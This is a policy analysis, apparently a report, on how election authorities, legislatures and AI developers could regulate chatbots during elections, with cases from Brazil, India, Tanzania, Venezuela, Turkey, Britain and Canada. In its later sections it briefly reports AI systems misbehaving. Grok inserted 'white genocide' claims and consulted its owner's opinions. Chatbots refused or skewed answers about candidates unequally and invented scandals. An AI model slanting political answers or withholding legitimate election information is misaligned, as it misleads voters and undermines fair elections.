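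European cooperation has gone further because the participants share a law. In January 2025, before Germany's federal election, the German regulator for digital services and the European Commission tested how large platforms would respond to made-up cases of election interference. The test did not cover chatbots, and neither organiser was an election authority.

European data protection authorities have cooperated closely over a chatbot. After Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023, they set up a joint task force, which wrote a common set of questions for OpenAI and published a report a year later. They could do this because they all apply the same privacy law. Election authorities apply different laws and hold their votes on different dates, so an answer that is illegal in Brazil may be legal in Portugal.

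## How people in power could use these rules against opponents

The more power an election authority has over foreign chatbots, the more damage a government can do by controlling the authority. A governing party could fill it with loyalists or write offences so vague that they cover ordinary criticism. It could complain about its opponents' breaches and ignore its own, or obtain an order so close to polling day that nobody can appeal in time. It could also press developers to stop their chatbots from discussing a scandal.

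A government can keep a scandal out of a chatbot's answers more easily than out of the press. To stop newspapers from covering it, the government has to pressure many editors, each of whom knows what is missing and may talk about it. A chatbot's developer can apply one filter to millions of conversations, so that users who ask about the scandal get a polite refusal or an answer that leaves it out.

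### India's appointment law

Until 2023 India's president appointed election commissioners on the cabinet's advice, so in effect the government alone chose them. That March the Supreme Court created a selection panel of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice, to serve until parliament passed a law on appointments, according to PRS Legislative Research's *A law passed by Parliament could help improve Supreme Court’s Election Commission*. The law parliament passed that December replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister whom the prime minister nominates, which gives the government two of the three votes.

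Opposition politicians and civil society groups challenged the law, arguing that the prime minister and his nominee will always be "the deciding factor", according to Lokmat Times' *Can courts direct Parliament to include CJI in EC selection panel*. JURIST's *India Supreme Court refuses stay on law regulating election commissioners* (2024) reports that in January 2024 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but refused to suspend the law. Two commissioners chosen under the law helped to run that year's general election. Vajiram & Ravi's *SC Questions Election Commission Appointment Process* (2026) reports that one of them, Gyanesh Kumar, later became chief commissioner, although the opposition leader formally dissented and asked the government to wait for the court.

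At a hearing in May 2026 the judges asked why the panel needed a minister and said the process must "both be independent and appear independent", according to South First's *‘The third member should be neutral’* (2026). IANS's *CEC, ECs appointment law* (2026) reports that the two judges disagreed on 23 September about how to proceed. Justice Dipankar Datta thought the 2023 judgment had already settled that the government must not have exclusive control over appointments, while Justice Satish Chandra Sharma wanted a larger bench to decide. By 5 December, almost three years after parliament passed the law, the court had formed a bench of five judges but had not ruled on whether the law is constitutional, according to webindia123's *SC constitutes 5-judge bench to hear challenge to 2023 law* (2026).

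The new panel is more open than the system before 2023 because the opposition leader takes part and can object publicly, though the objection cannot change the result. The law does not prove that any commissioner has favoured the government, but it weakens the Commission's defence when Congress accuses it of pursuing Mallikarjun Kharge's remarks about Narendra Modi while overlooking Modi's own conduct. A commission with neutrally chosen members could answer that it had no reason to take sides.

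### When the government controls the authority

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts in each country to rate whether the election authority can apply the law impartially, on a five-point scale from control by the incumbent government to full autonomy. Its annual reports have found these ratings falling in countries where democracy is eroding. The scale measures practice because formal independence is weak evidence of impartiality. Sarah Birch, in *Electoral Institutions and Popular Confidence in Electoral Processes* (2008), compared 28 elections and found that voters had no more confidence in those run by formally independent bodies than in others.

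Tanzania's electoral commission, whose members the president appoints, used a conduct code to remove the main opposition party from an election. In April 2025 it disqualified Chadema from that October's vote for not signing the code. Chadema was refusing to take part without electoral reforms, and prosecutors had charged its leader, Tundu Lissu, with treason the same week. The requirement to sign was not unusual, since South Africa also makes every party sign a code. President Samia Suluhu Hassan won nearly 98 percent of the vote. Tanzania's constitution bars courts from reviewing a presidential result once the commission has declared it.

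Tanzania's communications regulator restricted online media in the same period. In October 2024 it suspended the online licences of the company that publishes *The Citizen* for 30 days over an animated video about people who had disappeared or been killed. The video was clearly not real footage, but the regulator said it threatened national unity. In September 2025, weeks before the election, it suspended the discussion site JamiiForums for 90 days, accusing it of misleading the public and disparaging the president. A regulator that acts this way could easily use a rule against misleading AI content to punish chatbot answers it disliked.

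In Venezuela, the official who disqualified the government's leading opponent went on to run the election. In June 2023, when Elvis Amoroso was comptroller general, his office confirmed that María Corina Machado could not hold public office for 15 years. Two months later the National Assembly, which President Nicolás Maduro's party controlled, put Amoroso on the National Electoral Council, and he became its head. After the vote in July 2024, the council declared Maduro the winner without publishing results for each polling station. The opposition published tally sheets from more than 80 percent of the voting machines, which showed its candidate, Edmundo González, far ahead. Maduro then had X blocked for ten days.

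Venezuela also shows why rules that look harmless can be dangerous. If the law had required chatbots to repeat the election authority's official information, they would have told Venezuelans that Maduro had won and left out the tally sheets. A duty to give official polling dates and locations is much safer, because a government that published a false date would mislead its own supporters too. But a government could still give wrong locations for districts that support the opposition, so chatbots should be free to add that parties or observers dispute the official information.

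Turkey's government has shaped election coverage both by using regulators and by weakening them. The Supreme Election Council, which runs elections, could punish private broadcasters for unbalanced campaign coverage until February 2017, when the government abolished that power by emergency decree. Two months later, the country held a referendum on giving the president more authority. The broadcasting regulator, RTÜK, can still fine stations and take them off the air. Parliament elects RTÜK's nine members in proportion to the parties' seats, which gives the governing alliance a majority.

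Opposition members of RTÜK, Turkey's broadcasting regulator, have used their access to information well. One of them, İlhan Taşcı, reported that in April 2023, the month before a presidential election, state television gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan more than 32 hours of coverage and his main rival 32 minutes. But they cannot outvote the majority. In March 2025, after police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and Erdoğan's most likely challenger, RTÜK ordered the opposition channel Sözcü TV off the air for ten days over its coverage of the protests that followed.

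Turkey also has a vague offence that would be easy to apply to chatbots. Since October 2022, people have risked up to three years in prison for publicly spreading false information about matters such as security or public order, if they do so in a way likely to disturb the peace and with the aim of causing fear or panic. Prosecutors decide at the outset what counts as false and what the speaker intended. The possibility of an investigation may be enough to make a company limit what its chatbot says.

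### Making chatbots silent

In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of the chatbot Grok's posts on X because they insulted President Erdoğan. Many of these posts were vulgar and had no value to voters. But insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison, and prosecutors have used the law against journalists and opposition politicians. The same law could cover a chatbot's summary of his critics' accusations.

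India's government got a similar result less formally. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Modi was a fascist, and it answered that some experts had described his policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. About a week later, the ministry issued its short-lived demand that companies seek permission to launch new models, and Google then blocked election questions in India.

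Google had already announced that it would limit such answers around the world, so nobody can prove that the minister caused the change. The effect of informal pressure is generally hard to prove. A company can appeal against an order, and journalists can report on it, but when a company adds a filter after a minister's angry post, a court has nothing to review.

Politicians could also misuse Brazil's ban on voting advice to silence chatbots, although there is no evidence that the court intended this. A candidate's lawyers could argue that an accurate answer about corruption inquiries indirectly disfavours their client, and a cautious developer might block the subject. The text contains no exception for accurate, sourced information about a candidate's record. Adding one would remove the risk with little downside.

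### Two AI videos in Brazil

Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, is harder for any one president to control. According to Brasil de Fato, three of its seven members come from the Supreme Court, two come from the Superior Court of Justice, and the president names the other two, who are lawyers. The president must choose the lawyers from a list that the Supreme Court draws up, according to Rede Onda Digital's *STF define lista com 4 nomes para Lula escolher novos ministros*. Members serve two years and can serve a second term.

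A president can still gain from appointing election judges. In May 2023 Lula chose two lawyers from a list of four to join Brazil's electoral court, the TSE, when it was clear that they would help to judge Jair Bolsonaro. Both voted the following month to bar Bolsonaro from office. The vote was five to two, and would have been three to two without them. By 2026 the advantage had moved to the other side. The Rio Times' *Nunes Marques Leads Brazil Electoral Court Before 2026 Vote* (2026) reports that Kassio Nunes Marques became the first of Bolsonaro's Supreme Court appointees to lead the TSE. Another, André Mendonça, became the court's vice-president. Bolsonaro's son was running for president at the time.

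The campaign soon produced two cases about AI videos, one from each side. On 13 June Lindbergh Farias, a federal deputy from Lula's Workers' Party, posted an apparently AI-made video in which "Lula's team" beat its opponents at football. The figures looked like Lula, Farias and Flávio Bolsonaro, and the caption linked the Bolsonaro family to militias. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party asked the TSE to remove it, and Mendonça, the judge in charge, ordered Farias to take it down within 24 hours.

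Mendonça objected to the video because its images looked real enough to confuse some viewers and carried no clear label. He wrote that satire, even harsh satire, was no reason for the court to intervene. The order allowed Farias to keep criticising Flávio Bolsonaro and to repost the video with a label. Mendonça refused the party's requests to block copies automatically, remove the video from other platforms and warn those platforms in advance, because broad measures might also restrict journalism and legitimate criticism. The full court upheld the order unanimously on 14 August.

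The other case was about Jair Bolsonaro, who is serving 27 years and three months under house arrest for plotting a coup. On 25 July the Liberal Party opened its convention with an AI-generated video of Bolsonaro, in which he said he was "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision", according to The Brazilian Report's *An AI Bolsonaro tests Brazil's election courts* (2026). The video also included a request that delegates welcome Flávio as their candidate. An alliance led by the Workers' Party asked the court to remove the video and punish Flávio for unlawful early campaigning. Flávio's lawyers replied that delegates had been told it was AI, according to Grecchi's *Eleições 2026* (2026).

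On 1 September the court voted four to three against a fine. The majority held that the video belonged to a party meeting and contained no explicit request for votes. Nunes Marques added that streaming the meeting online did not automatically make it advertising aimed at voters (TVT News, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro*, 2026). In a separate five-to-two vote, the court defined a deepfake as realistic synthetic content that creates, reproduces or alters a person's image, voice or speech. This includes dead and fictional people (AP, 2026). The ban applies only when someone uses such content as election advertising.

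TVT News names the four judges who opposed the fine. Jair Bolsonaro appointed two of them, Nunes Marques and Mendonça, to the Supreme Court. Lula appointed the third, Dias Toffoli, to the same court, and Lula's successor, Dilma Rousseff, appointed the fourth, Antonio Carlos Ferreira, to the Superior Court of Justice. If the court's membership had not changed since mid-August, the three who wanted a fine were Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, another Rousseff appointee, and the two lawyers Lula had named, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha. Toffoli and Ferreira, both appointed by Workers' Party presidents, cast the deciding votes, which weakens the case that the ruling was partisan, even though Bolsonaro's appointees and Lula's lawyers took opposite sides.

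Azevedo Marques, one of the lawyers, also took a position in August that did not depend on who benefited. He wrote that inventing speech for a real person is unlawful in itself, even if it deceives nobody, and joined the order against Lula's ally. A vote to fine Flávio Bolsonaro would follow from the same principle. Mendonça's two votes both helped Flávio, but there is a legal reason for the difference between them, because the football video had no clear label and Farias had posted it to the public.

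The Workers' Party has a better complaint about consistency. In May, TSE (2026) unanimously rejected an appeal by Evandro Leitão, one of the party's politicians, over a deepfake in his 2024 campaign for mayor of Fortaleza. That judgment treated the ban as strict, but four months later the court read it more narrowly in a case about the opposition's presidential candidate. The two rulings can be reconciled because Leitão's deepfake was campaign material on a social network, but voters didn't learn what the ban covered until 33 days before the first round.

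The convention case also shows how a rule can apply to everyone and still hurt one side more. Lula could record his own endorsements, while the Liberal Party's best-known politician could not legally speak in public. A complete ban on synthetic speech would therefore have hurt the opposition more. But allowing the avatar let the party get around restrictions a court had placed on a convicted man, which helps explain why the case divided the judges.

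### The incumbent's coalition against Meta

In October Lula's coalition won the orders that required Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally. The case seems different from the abuse critics fear, even though a sitting president's lawyers got judges to change a foreign company's products shortly before a vote. An incumbent is also a candidate, and has a right to complain when a chatbot refuses far more requests for images of him than of his opponent. The orders protected both men, and judges appointed by rival presidents later voted for the fine.

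The coalition made more worrying requests in another case, two days before the runoff. According to Patriolino (2026), in *Entenda acusações de favorecimento a Flávio que a Meta deve explicar*, it asked the court to make Meta and X stop giving special reach to three named accounts, two of them bearing Flávio Bolsonaro's name, and suspend automatic translation of posts and comments that mentioned the presidential candidates. It also asked for Lula to receive extra exposure as compensation for paid promotion that had failed. Villas Bôas Cueva gave the companies 24 hours to explain how they distributed political content and used AI, and set a fine of 500,000 reais a day for failing to do so. His order was much milder than one to reduce an opponent's reach, but a more compliant judge could have granted everything the coalition requested.

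The same complaint gave an example of the opposite problem. According to the coalition, Meta removed a video critical of Flávio Bolsonaro within an hour under its rules on AI election content, although nobody had used AI to make it. If the coalition is right, Meta used a rule meant to protect voters from fakes to remove genuine criticism of a candidate, without a judge's order.

Late orders cause trouble even when they are justified. At 5.01 p.m. on the day of the runoff, as polls were due to close, the Supreme Court judge Cristiano Zanin extended voting until 7 p.m. Lula's coalition had asked for the extension because cities such as Salvador and São Paulo were short of buses. Lula had appointed Zanin, his former defence lawyer, to the court. Polling stations that had already closed did not reopen. Flávio Bolsonaro called the order "unacceptable", refused to concede and demanded that the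 election be annulled, although his own campaign had asked for longer voting in areas hit by floods and power cuts.

The next day Nunes Marques said the extension had not changed the result, as MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son’s case* (2026) reports. His background made the statement more convincing than it would have been from Zanin. But it came after the vote, when no appeal could restore the conditions the losing side wanted. The effect of an order to a chatbot on the last afternoon would be even harder to assess, because nobody could reconstruct what voters would otherwise have read.

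### Pressure on companies, and the preferences of their owners

Governments can still influence the rules when developers set them. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Vendors may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts must also make a vendor pay for removing its model if an agency cancels because the vendor broke these principles.

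Much of this resembles what developers already promise. But diversity, equity and inclusion is the only ideology the order names as a threat to neutrality, and the order treats ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. A model that repeated conservative dogma would also break the general principle, but a company trying to keep its contracts knows which mistakes the government is looking for. The order applies only to what agencies buy, and companies can supply them with a separate version. Maintaining two versions that handle politics differently is extra work, though, so a company may change the one everybody uses.

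State officials can apply pressure too. In the same month, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might break consumer protection law. A demand like this can affect companies even if they never lose a case, because having a chatbot decline to rank presidents is much easier than answering an investigation.

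A chatbot's owner can also skew its answers without a government's help. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Elon Musk had made similar claims, but xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without permission. In July, users noticed that a new version of Grok sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. Voters and candidates had no right to have this corrected.

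An owner's bias does less damage than a captured election authority in one respect. It affects only that company's products, while an authority can stop every large chatbot from answering the same questions. A voter who distrusts Grok can ask Claude or Gemini, and differences between their answers may reveal the bias. Comparing chatbots no longer protects voters if a government buys from all the big developers and they all adjust their models in the same direction. It also offers little protection where one chatbot dominates, as Meta AI might in a country where most people rely on WhatsApp.

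Whether election authorities or AI companies should set the rules therefore depends a good deal on the country. In Tanzania or in Maduro's Venezuela, a foreign company would probably have served voters better by ignoring the election authority than by obeying it. In Brazil, the court corrected an inequality that Meta had created and not reliably fixed. A rule that gave every election authority the same power over chatbots would treat these cases alike.

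### Safeguards that would have mattered

How members are appointed matters most, because members loyal to the government can defeat nearly every other protection. The governing side must need somebody else's vote to appoint them, since reserving a seat for the opposition was not enough on India's selection panel or Turkey's broadcasting regulator. In Mexico, two-thirds of the lower house must agree on members of the National Electoral Institute. When the parties could not agree in 2023, the house chose four members by lot from shortlists that some critics said already favoured the governing party.

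Requiring agreement can also stop an authority from working. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most major decisions need four votes. Trump removed a Democratic commissioner in February 2025, others left, and from May the commission had too few members to enforce anything. Deadlock may be acceptable when an authority is deciding whether to restrict a chatbot's answer about a candidate, but a process prone to deadlock would be a poor way to correct a wrong polling date.

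Brazil instead draws most of the TSE's members from courts whose judges were appointed by several presidents. This worked fairly well in 2026, when no president's appointees could decide the AI video case alone. The two seats for lawyers are the weak point, because a sitting president fills them and may also decide before a campaign whether to reappoint the lawyers who hold them.

Finalizing the rules early makes it harder to aim them at a particular opponent. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, recommends that countries not change the fundamental parts of their election law in the year before a vote. Brazil's court published its AI resolution seven months ahead, but settled the meaning of "deepfake" after the official campaign had begun. It could have issued worked examples in March, including one of a synthetic endorsement at a party convention.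 The drawback of early rules is that a model released in August may behave in ways nobody foresaw in January.

An easy way to check whether an order's wording is symmetrical is to swap the candidates' names and see whether it still makes sense. The instruction that Meta AI apply the same criterion to Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro passes this test. A request to limit three named accounts fails it and needs evidence that those accounts broke a rule that applies to everyone. The test would not have helped Chadema, because Tanzania's code was the same for every party. Detecting selective enforcement requires a published record of all complaints, including those the authority rejected or left unanswered.

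Publishing orders matters more for chatbots than for social media, because a removed post usually has an author who notices. Brazil's orders to X in 2024 were sealed, so outsiders could not judge whether the Supreme Court had been fair. The ruling on the football video is a much better model, since anyone can read what the party requested, what Mendonça refused and why. An order about a chatbot should be equally public and specify which kinds of answer must change. The authority could keep the details of a filter confidential, but it should disclose that a subject is blocked.

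A quick appeal needs a deadline with a consequence if the authority misses it. For example, an order from a single judge could lapse after 48 hours unless a full panel confirmed it. Even that is too slow in the final two days, when the kind of order matters more than the procedure. Mistakenly ordering a company to have its chatbot link to the official list of polling stations does little harm, but ordering it to stop the chatbot discussing an allegation could deprive voters of true information when they need it. The law could therefore allow orders that add information until the polls close, but forbid new restrictions on answers about candidates in the last days. Some convincing lies would then not be corrected by order, but chatbots, newspapers and rival campaigns could still rebut them.

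Restrictions should also expire. Brazil's orders to Meta ended with the runoff, so they could not go on limiting what people could learn about the winner. Trump's procurement order has no end date. An expiry date forces whoever wants to keep a restriction to defend it again, possibly before different judges or a new parliament. Expiry works only if developers then remove the filter, so they should have to confirm publicly that they have, and outsiders should check by asking the blocked questions again.

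## Ways to divide the work between authorities, companies and others

The work consists of writing rules for chatbots, testing whether chatbots follow them and punishing companies that break them. Under full public control, an election authority does all of this. Under full company discretion, the developer writes and tests its own policy, and governments can only ask it to do better. For example, Bernard reports that US Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election content. Most proposals that researchers and campaigners made in 2026 fall between these extremes.

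### Official data that chatbots must use

An election authority could publish polling dates, ID rules, polling places and the official list of candidates in a form that programs can read, and the law could require chatbots to use this data. When someone asked where to vote, the chatbot would ask for a postcode, look up the address and link to the source. The authority could run a script to check chatbots' answers against its database. A regulator could then fine any company that left a reported error uncorrected for more than a day.

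American voters already have a voluntary version of this in ChatGPT, which includes data from Democracy Works. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that the data was available across languages, and wrote that election officials "remain the authority on voting rules and certified results". A legal duty would require the same of companies without such an arrangement. It would also address some of the errors Demos found in its Scottish test, where about a third of answers contained a mistake.

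Someone first has to build the database. In Britain, hundreds of local councils choose the polling stations, and the Electoral Commission relies on a small nonprofit, Democracy Club, to gather the addresses. If a council moves a polling station on the morning of the vote and nobody updates the record, every chatbot that uses it will send voters to the wrong building. A chatbot may also fail to recognise that a question is about voting. For example, someone who writes "I've lost my passport, can I still go on Thursday?" needs the ID rules but hasn't mentioned an election.

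The main danger is abuse by a dishonest authority, so lawmakers should limit the duty to voting procedure and let chatbots report disputes about the official information. But a duty that narrow would do nothing about the invented scandals that Demos also found.

### Duties set by parliament

Demos wants the law to cover more than voting procedure. On 19 May 2026, its associate director Azzurra Moores told the House of Commons Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that rules should make chatbots accurate during election periods, limit their bias and require companies to publish more about how their services work. Parliament would write these duties and a regulator would enforce them. Moores proposed amending existing laws first, because a general AI law would take too long.

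She also gave an example of what happens without such duties. When the Electoral Commission asked X to remove an account that was spreading a lot of election misinformation, X refused because the account did not break X's policies.

The Commission might not be the regulator. According to Ball, its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said in October that judging candidates' rival claims was not its role. He wanted it to concentrate on falsehoods that could disrupt the election itself, such as a fake video of a candidate withdrawing. But he also called for more modern law. The Commission thinks it has detected a social network's algorithm favouring one side during a campaign, and Rangarajan said Britain had no law to deal with that. Britain would probably also lack a law to deal with a chatbot that began favouring one party.

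Full Fact's *The Representation of the People Bill does not protect UK democracy* calls for the Commission to have greater investigative powers. Full Fact and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) prefer that Ofcom, which already enforces Britain's online safety law, oversee the companies. They told the committee that companies should have to assess, under Ofcom's supervision, the risks their services pose to elections.

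A duty to assess risks is easier to defend than the duty to be accurate that Demos proposes, because Ofcom would not have to decide whether each answer about a candidate was true. It is also weaker, because a company could write a thorough assessment, adopt sensible safeguards and still give voters the wrong election date.

Demos's proposal to limit bias raises a harder problem, because a regulator would have to decide how much bias is too much. Whoever controls the regulator would then have some control over political argument. Britain has not settled how independent its Electoral Commission should be, and ministers can currently steer its work through a strategy and policy statement. *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*, a November 2026 letter from the campaign group Unlock Democracy, urged peers to support a clause abolishing that power. Baroness Finn had given notice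 to oppose the clause. The letter quotes Lord Evans, a former chair of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, who compared the power to "giving a toddler a gun". Giving Ofcom the job of judging bias would not remove the problem, because ministers appoint its chair.

### Plans that companies write themselves

A regulator can instead set the aims and let each company choose how to meet them, as Brazil's electoral court did when it required compliance plans. Erikson proposes a lighter version for countries that want to keep voting advice available. The law would require each company to have an internal policy on elections and voting advice, including measures against bias and errors. Companies would write the detailed rules and run most of the tests, and the authority would penalise those that had no policy or ignored their own.

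This would at least force a company such as xAI to decide what its chatbot should do and to tell the authority. It also suits products that change every few months, because the company can revise a safeguard without waiting for parliament to amend a law.

But a company that writes its own plan can choose targets it already meets. The authority could prevent this by giving every company the same questions and few measures, such as the share of answers with the correct polling date. The authority would then need much of the technical skill that the arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary.

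### Auditors with access

Erikson relies mainly on independent audits to hold the companies accountable. She objects to Brazil's ban because chatbots can explain politics at each voter's level, whereas traditional voting advice applications mostly attract educated people who already follow politics.

She suggests that a politically independent communications agency could oversee the audits, but notes that some countries, including Canada, don't have a suitable one. In the meantime, governments or companies could give universities and civil society groups money and data to carry out the audits. Another option is to require companies to hire outside auditors, as the EU's Digital Services Act does. California's legislature passed a bill requiring independent audits of AI models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

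Outside testers have already improved at least one chatbot. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes how research around the 2024 German state elections led to Microsoft's Copilot having substantially more reliable safeguards against election misinformation in German. But the group could not get enough data to study other chatbots as closely. In Britain, Hanno Fenech of CCDH told the Commons committee that researchers were still waiting for a legal right to companies' data, although 2025 legislation had given the government the power to create one.

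Auditors also need a standard to measure voting advice against. They could give a chatbot and an established voting advice application the same voter profiles and count how often they agree. But two established applications may rank the parties differently for the same voter because they ask different questions. Erikson insists that regulation must not prescribe a "right" way to vote, so rather than set a pass mark, auditors would do better to publish how often the chatbot ranks each party first, and for which kinds of voter.

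Publishing the results may not be enough to make companies improve. Erikson expects press coverage to push them to do so, but the Dutch data protection authority's first test was widely covered in October 2025, and its second, about five months later, found chatbots neglecting local parties. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient. It would be safer for a regulator to choose the auditor, bill the company and have the power to order a correction if the results are bad.

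### Campaign chatbots as political advertising

*Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief by Hause Lin for the Canadian AI institute Mila, deals with chatbots that parties and other groups deploy to win votes. Lin also co-wrote experiments on how well such chatbots persuade. In an online experiment during Canada's 2025 federal election, one in 11 participants who talked to a chatbot promoting Mark Carney switched to Carney, and one in 13 who talked to one promoting Pierre Poilievre switched to Poilievre. The experiment measured stated preferences, not votes.

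Elections Canada, the country's election authority, treats an online message as advertising only if it has, or would normally have, a "placement cost", meaning a charge for advertising space or access to an audience. If a party pays a news site to host its chatbot, the chatbot would plausibly count as advertising, and the party would then have to show who authorised it. The party generally doesn't have to show this if it puts the same chatbot on its own website, although the cost of building and running the chatbot still counts towards its election spending limit.

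Lin wants Elections Canada to issue guidance confirming that paid distribution of a chatbot counts as advertising, which would not require a new law. Lin also asks Parliament to make partisan chatbots display a permanent notice, all year round, that tells users they are talking to AI and names the chatbot's sponsor. During regulated periods before and during elections, sponsors would have to keep a written record of what the chatbot may promote or oppose and which claims it must not make. News organisations, academic researchers and voters using AI privately would be exempt.

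Canada would divide the work much as it does for other campaign spending. Parliament and Elections Canada would write the rules, Elections Canada would audit the parties' financial returns, and the separate Commissioner of Canada Elections would investigate violations. Officials would mostly need to read invoices and instructions, which is much easier than working out whether a model is neutral.

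Lin suggests in the brief that the computing cost of each conversation resembles a placement cost. If Elections Canada accepted that, a chatbot on a party's own website would also become advertising. Elsewhere, Lin assumes that it generally would not, so this point needs clarifying.

Spending limits may not restrict such chatbots much, because the chatbots cost so little to run. If a conversation cost 10 cents, a party could hold a million of them for $100,000, a tiny part of what a national party is allowed to spend. Limiting the chatbots' influence would therefore depend mainly on the notices, but these may not make a chatbot less persuasive, since Velez and colleagues found that open persuasion worked much better than covert persuasion. An anonymous foreign group running an open-weight model would probably ignore the rules on both spending and notices.

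Strict advertising rules can also drive companies out of the market. Erikson notes that the major platforms stopped carrying political adverts in the EU after it required more transparency. Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact warned the Commons committee that losing such adverts would favour politicians who already have large online followings. Some British peers want to go further. UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* would prohibit political adverts on online video and audio services, and Ofcom would enforce the ban. It would cover YouTube and smart speakers, but probably not an advert inside a chatbot's written answer.

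### The bills OpenAI supports

OpenAI's election proposals to Congress mostly concern people who spread fakes. The company supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI-generated audio and visual media about federal candidates, according to Campaigns & Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. OpenAI had already endorsed a bill of that name before the 2024 election. The other bill in its proposals, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act, would have the federal Election Assistance Commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices.

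Under the first bill, Congress would write the rule and courts would enforce it against anyone who knowingly distributed a fake. OpenAI would not have to change how ChatGPT answers voters, because a written answer is neither audio nor visual media. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements for developers based on what their models can do, but the company has not asked Congress for a comparable duty on election answers.

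American courts could also strike down a federal ban on deepfakes, as they did California's and Hawaii's laws. The federal bill is narrower than Hawaii's law, which also covered reckless distribution, and OpenAI pointed to the bill's exceptions for protected speech. But the bill's defenders would still have to show that fact-checking and existing laws are not enough.

Britain has no such ban. Mortimer reports that when a fake video showed the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK in October 2025, the police told Freeman it did not meet the legal test for a crime. The problem may be growing. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told the Commons committee that researchers had found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation during the 2024 general election campaign, and that about 6 percent of voters recalled seeing a specific political deepfake. *Almost one in three voters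 saw 'deepfake' AI content of candidates* (Lepper, 2026) reports that in a Demos poll before the May 2026 elections, 30 percent said they had seen AI-generated content about a candidate or politician. That question was much broader, so the two percentages do not measure any increase.

### Different rule-makers for different behaviour

These arrangements can be combined, because a body may be well placed to regulate one kind of behaviour but badly placed to regulate another. The table applies the four tests to five kinds of behaviour and suggests who should make the rule for each in a country with a reasonably independent election authority.

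| Behaviour | Legitimacy | Technical capacity | Reach | Resistance to abuse | Best rule-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting procedure | Strong: the authority already runs the vote | Easy to check against official data | Good for large chatbots, which lose little by complying | Good if chatbots may report disputes | Election authority |
| Facts about candidates | Strong for the official list, weak for claims about a candidate's record | List easy to check; other claims need local knowledge | Good for large chatbots, poor for small foreign ones | Poor if officials decide which allegations are true | Authority for the list; developers for the rest, with outside audits |
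| Voting advice | Disputed: rules affect both voters' freedom and parties' chances | Developers can adjust it and auditors can measure it, but no agreed standard exists | Poor for open-weight models and foreign apps | Poor if an authority judges individual answers | Legislature for disclosure and audits; developers for the method |
| Persuasion on behalf of a campaign | Strong where the authority already regulates campaign spending | Mostly a matter of accounts and records | Good for domestic parties, poor for anonymous foreign groups | Fair if the authority publishes its decisions | Legislature, with the authority applying campaign law |
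| Fake images of candidates | Strong against deception, weak against satire | Developers can limit what their tools make; detection is unreliable | Poor for open-weight image generators | Poor if politicians can have satire removed | Legislature and courts, plus developers' own limits |

Rules on facts about candidates need to come from both election authorities and AI companies, because officials can settle only some of those facts. If a chatbot tells voters in a Scottish constituency that a nonexistent person is standing, the authority can check the list of nominations and order a correction. If the chatbot describes an expenses scandal, the authority has no such list and would have to investigate the claim, perhaps while the politician concerned was in government and wanted the answer removed. A developer can require its chatbot to cite a reliable source for any allegation and say nothing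 if it finds none. Auditors can then check whether the chatbot applies this standard equally to every party, and a candidate harmed by a serious falsehood can still go to court.

The legislature has the best claim to decide whether chatbots may offer voting advice, since a ban would take that advice away from voters who want it. If it allows the advice, it can require companies to tell users how the chatbot matched them to a party, disclose any payment and give auditors access. Developers would choose the matching method, because they can adjust it as their models change. The election authority could just supply the full list of candidates, so that its officials never have to decide which party a chatbot should have recommended to a voter.
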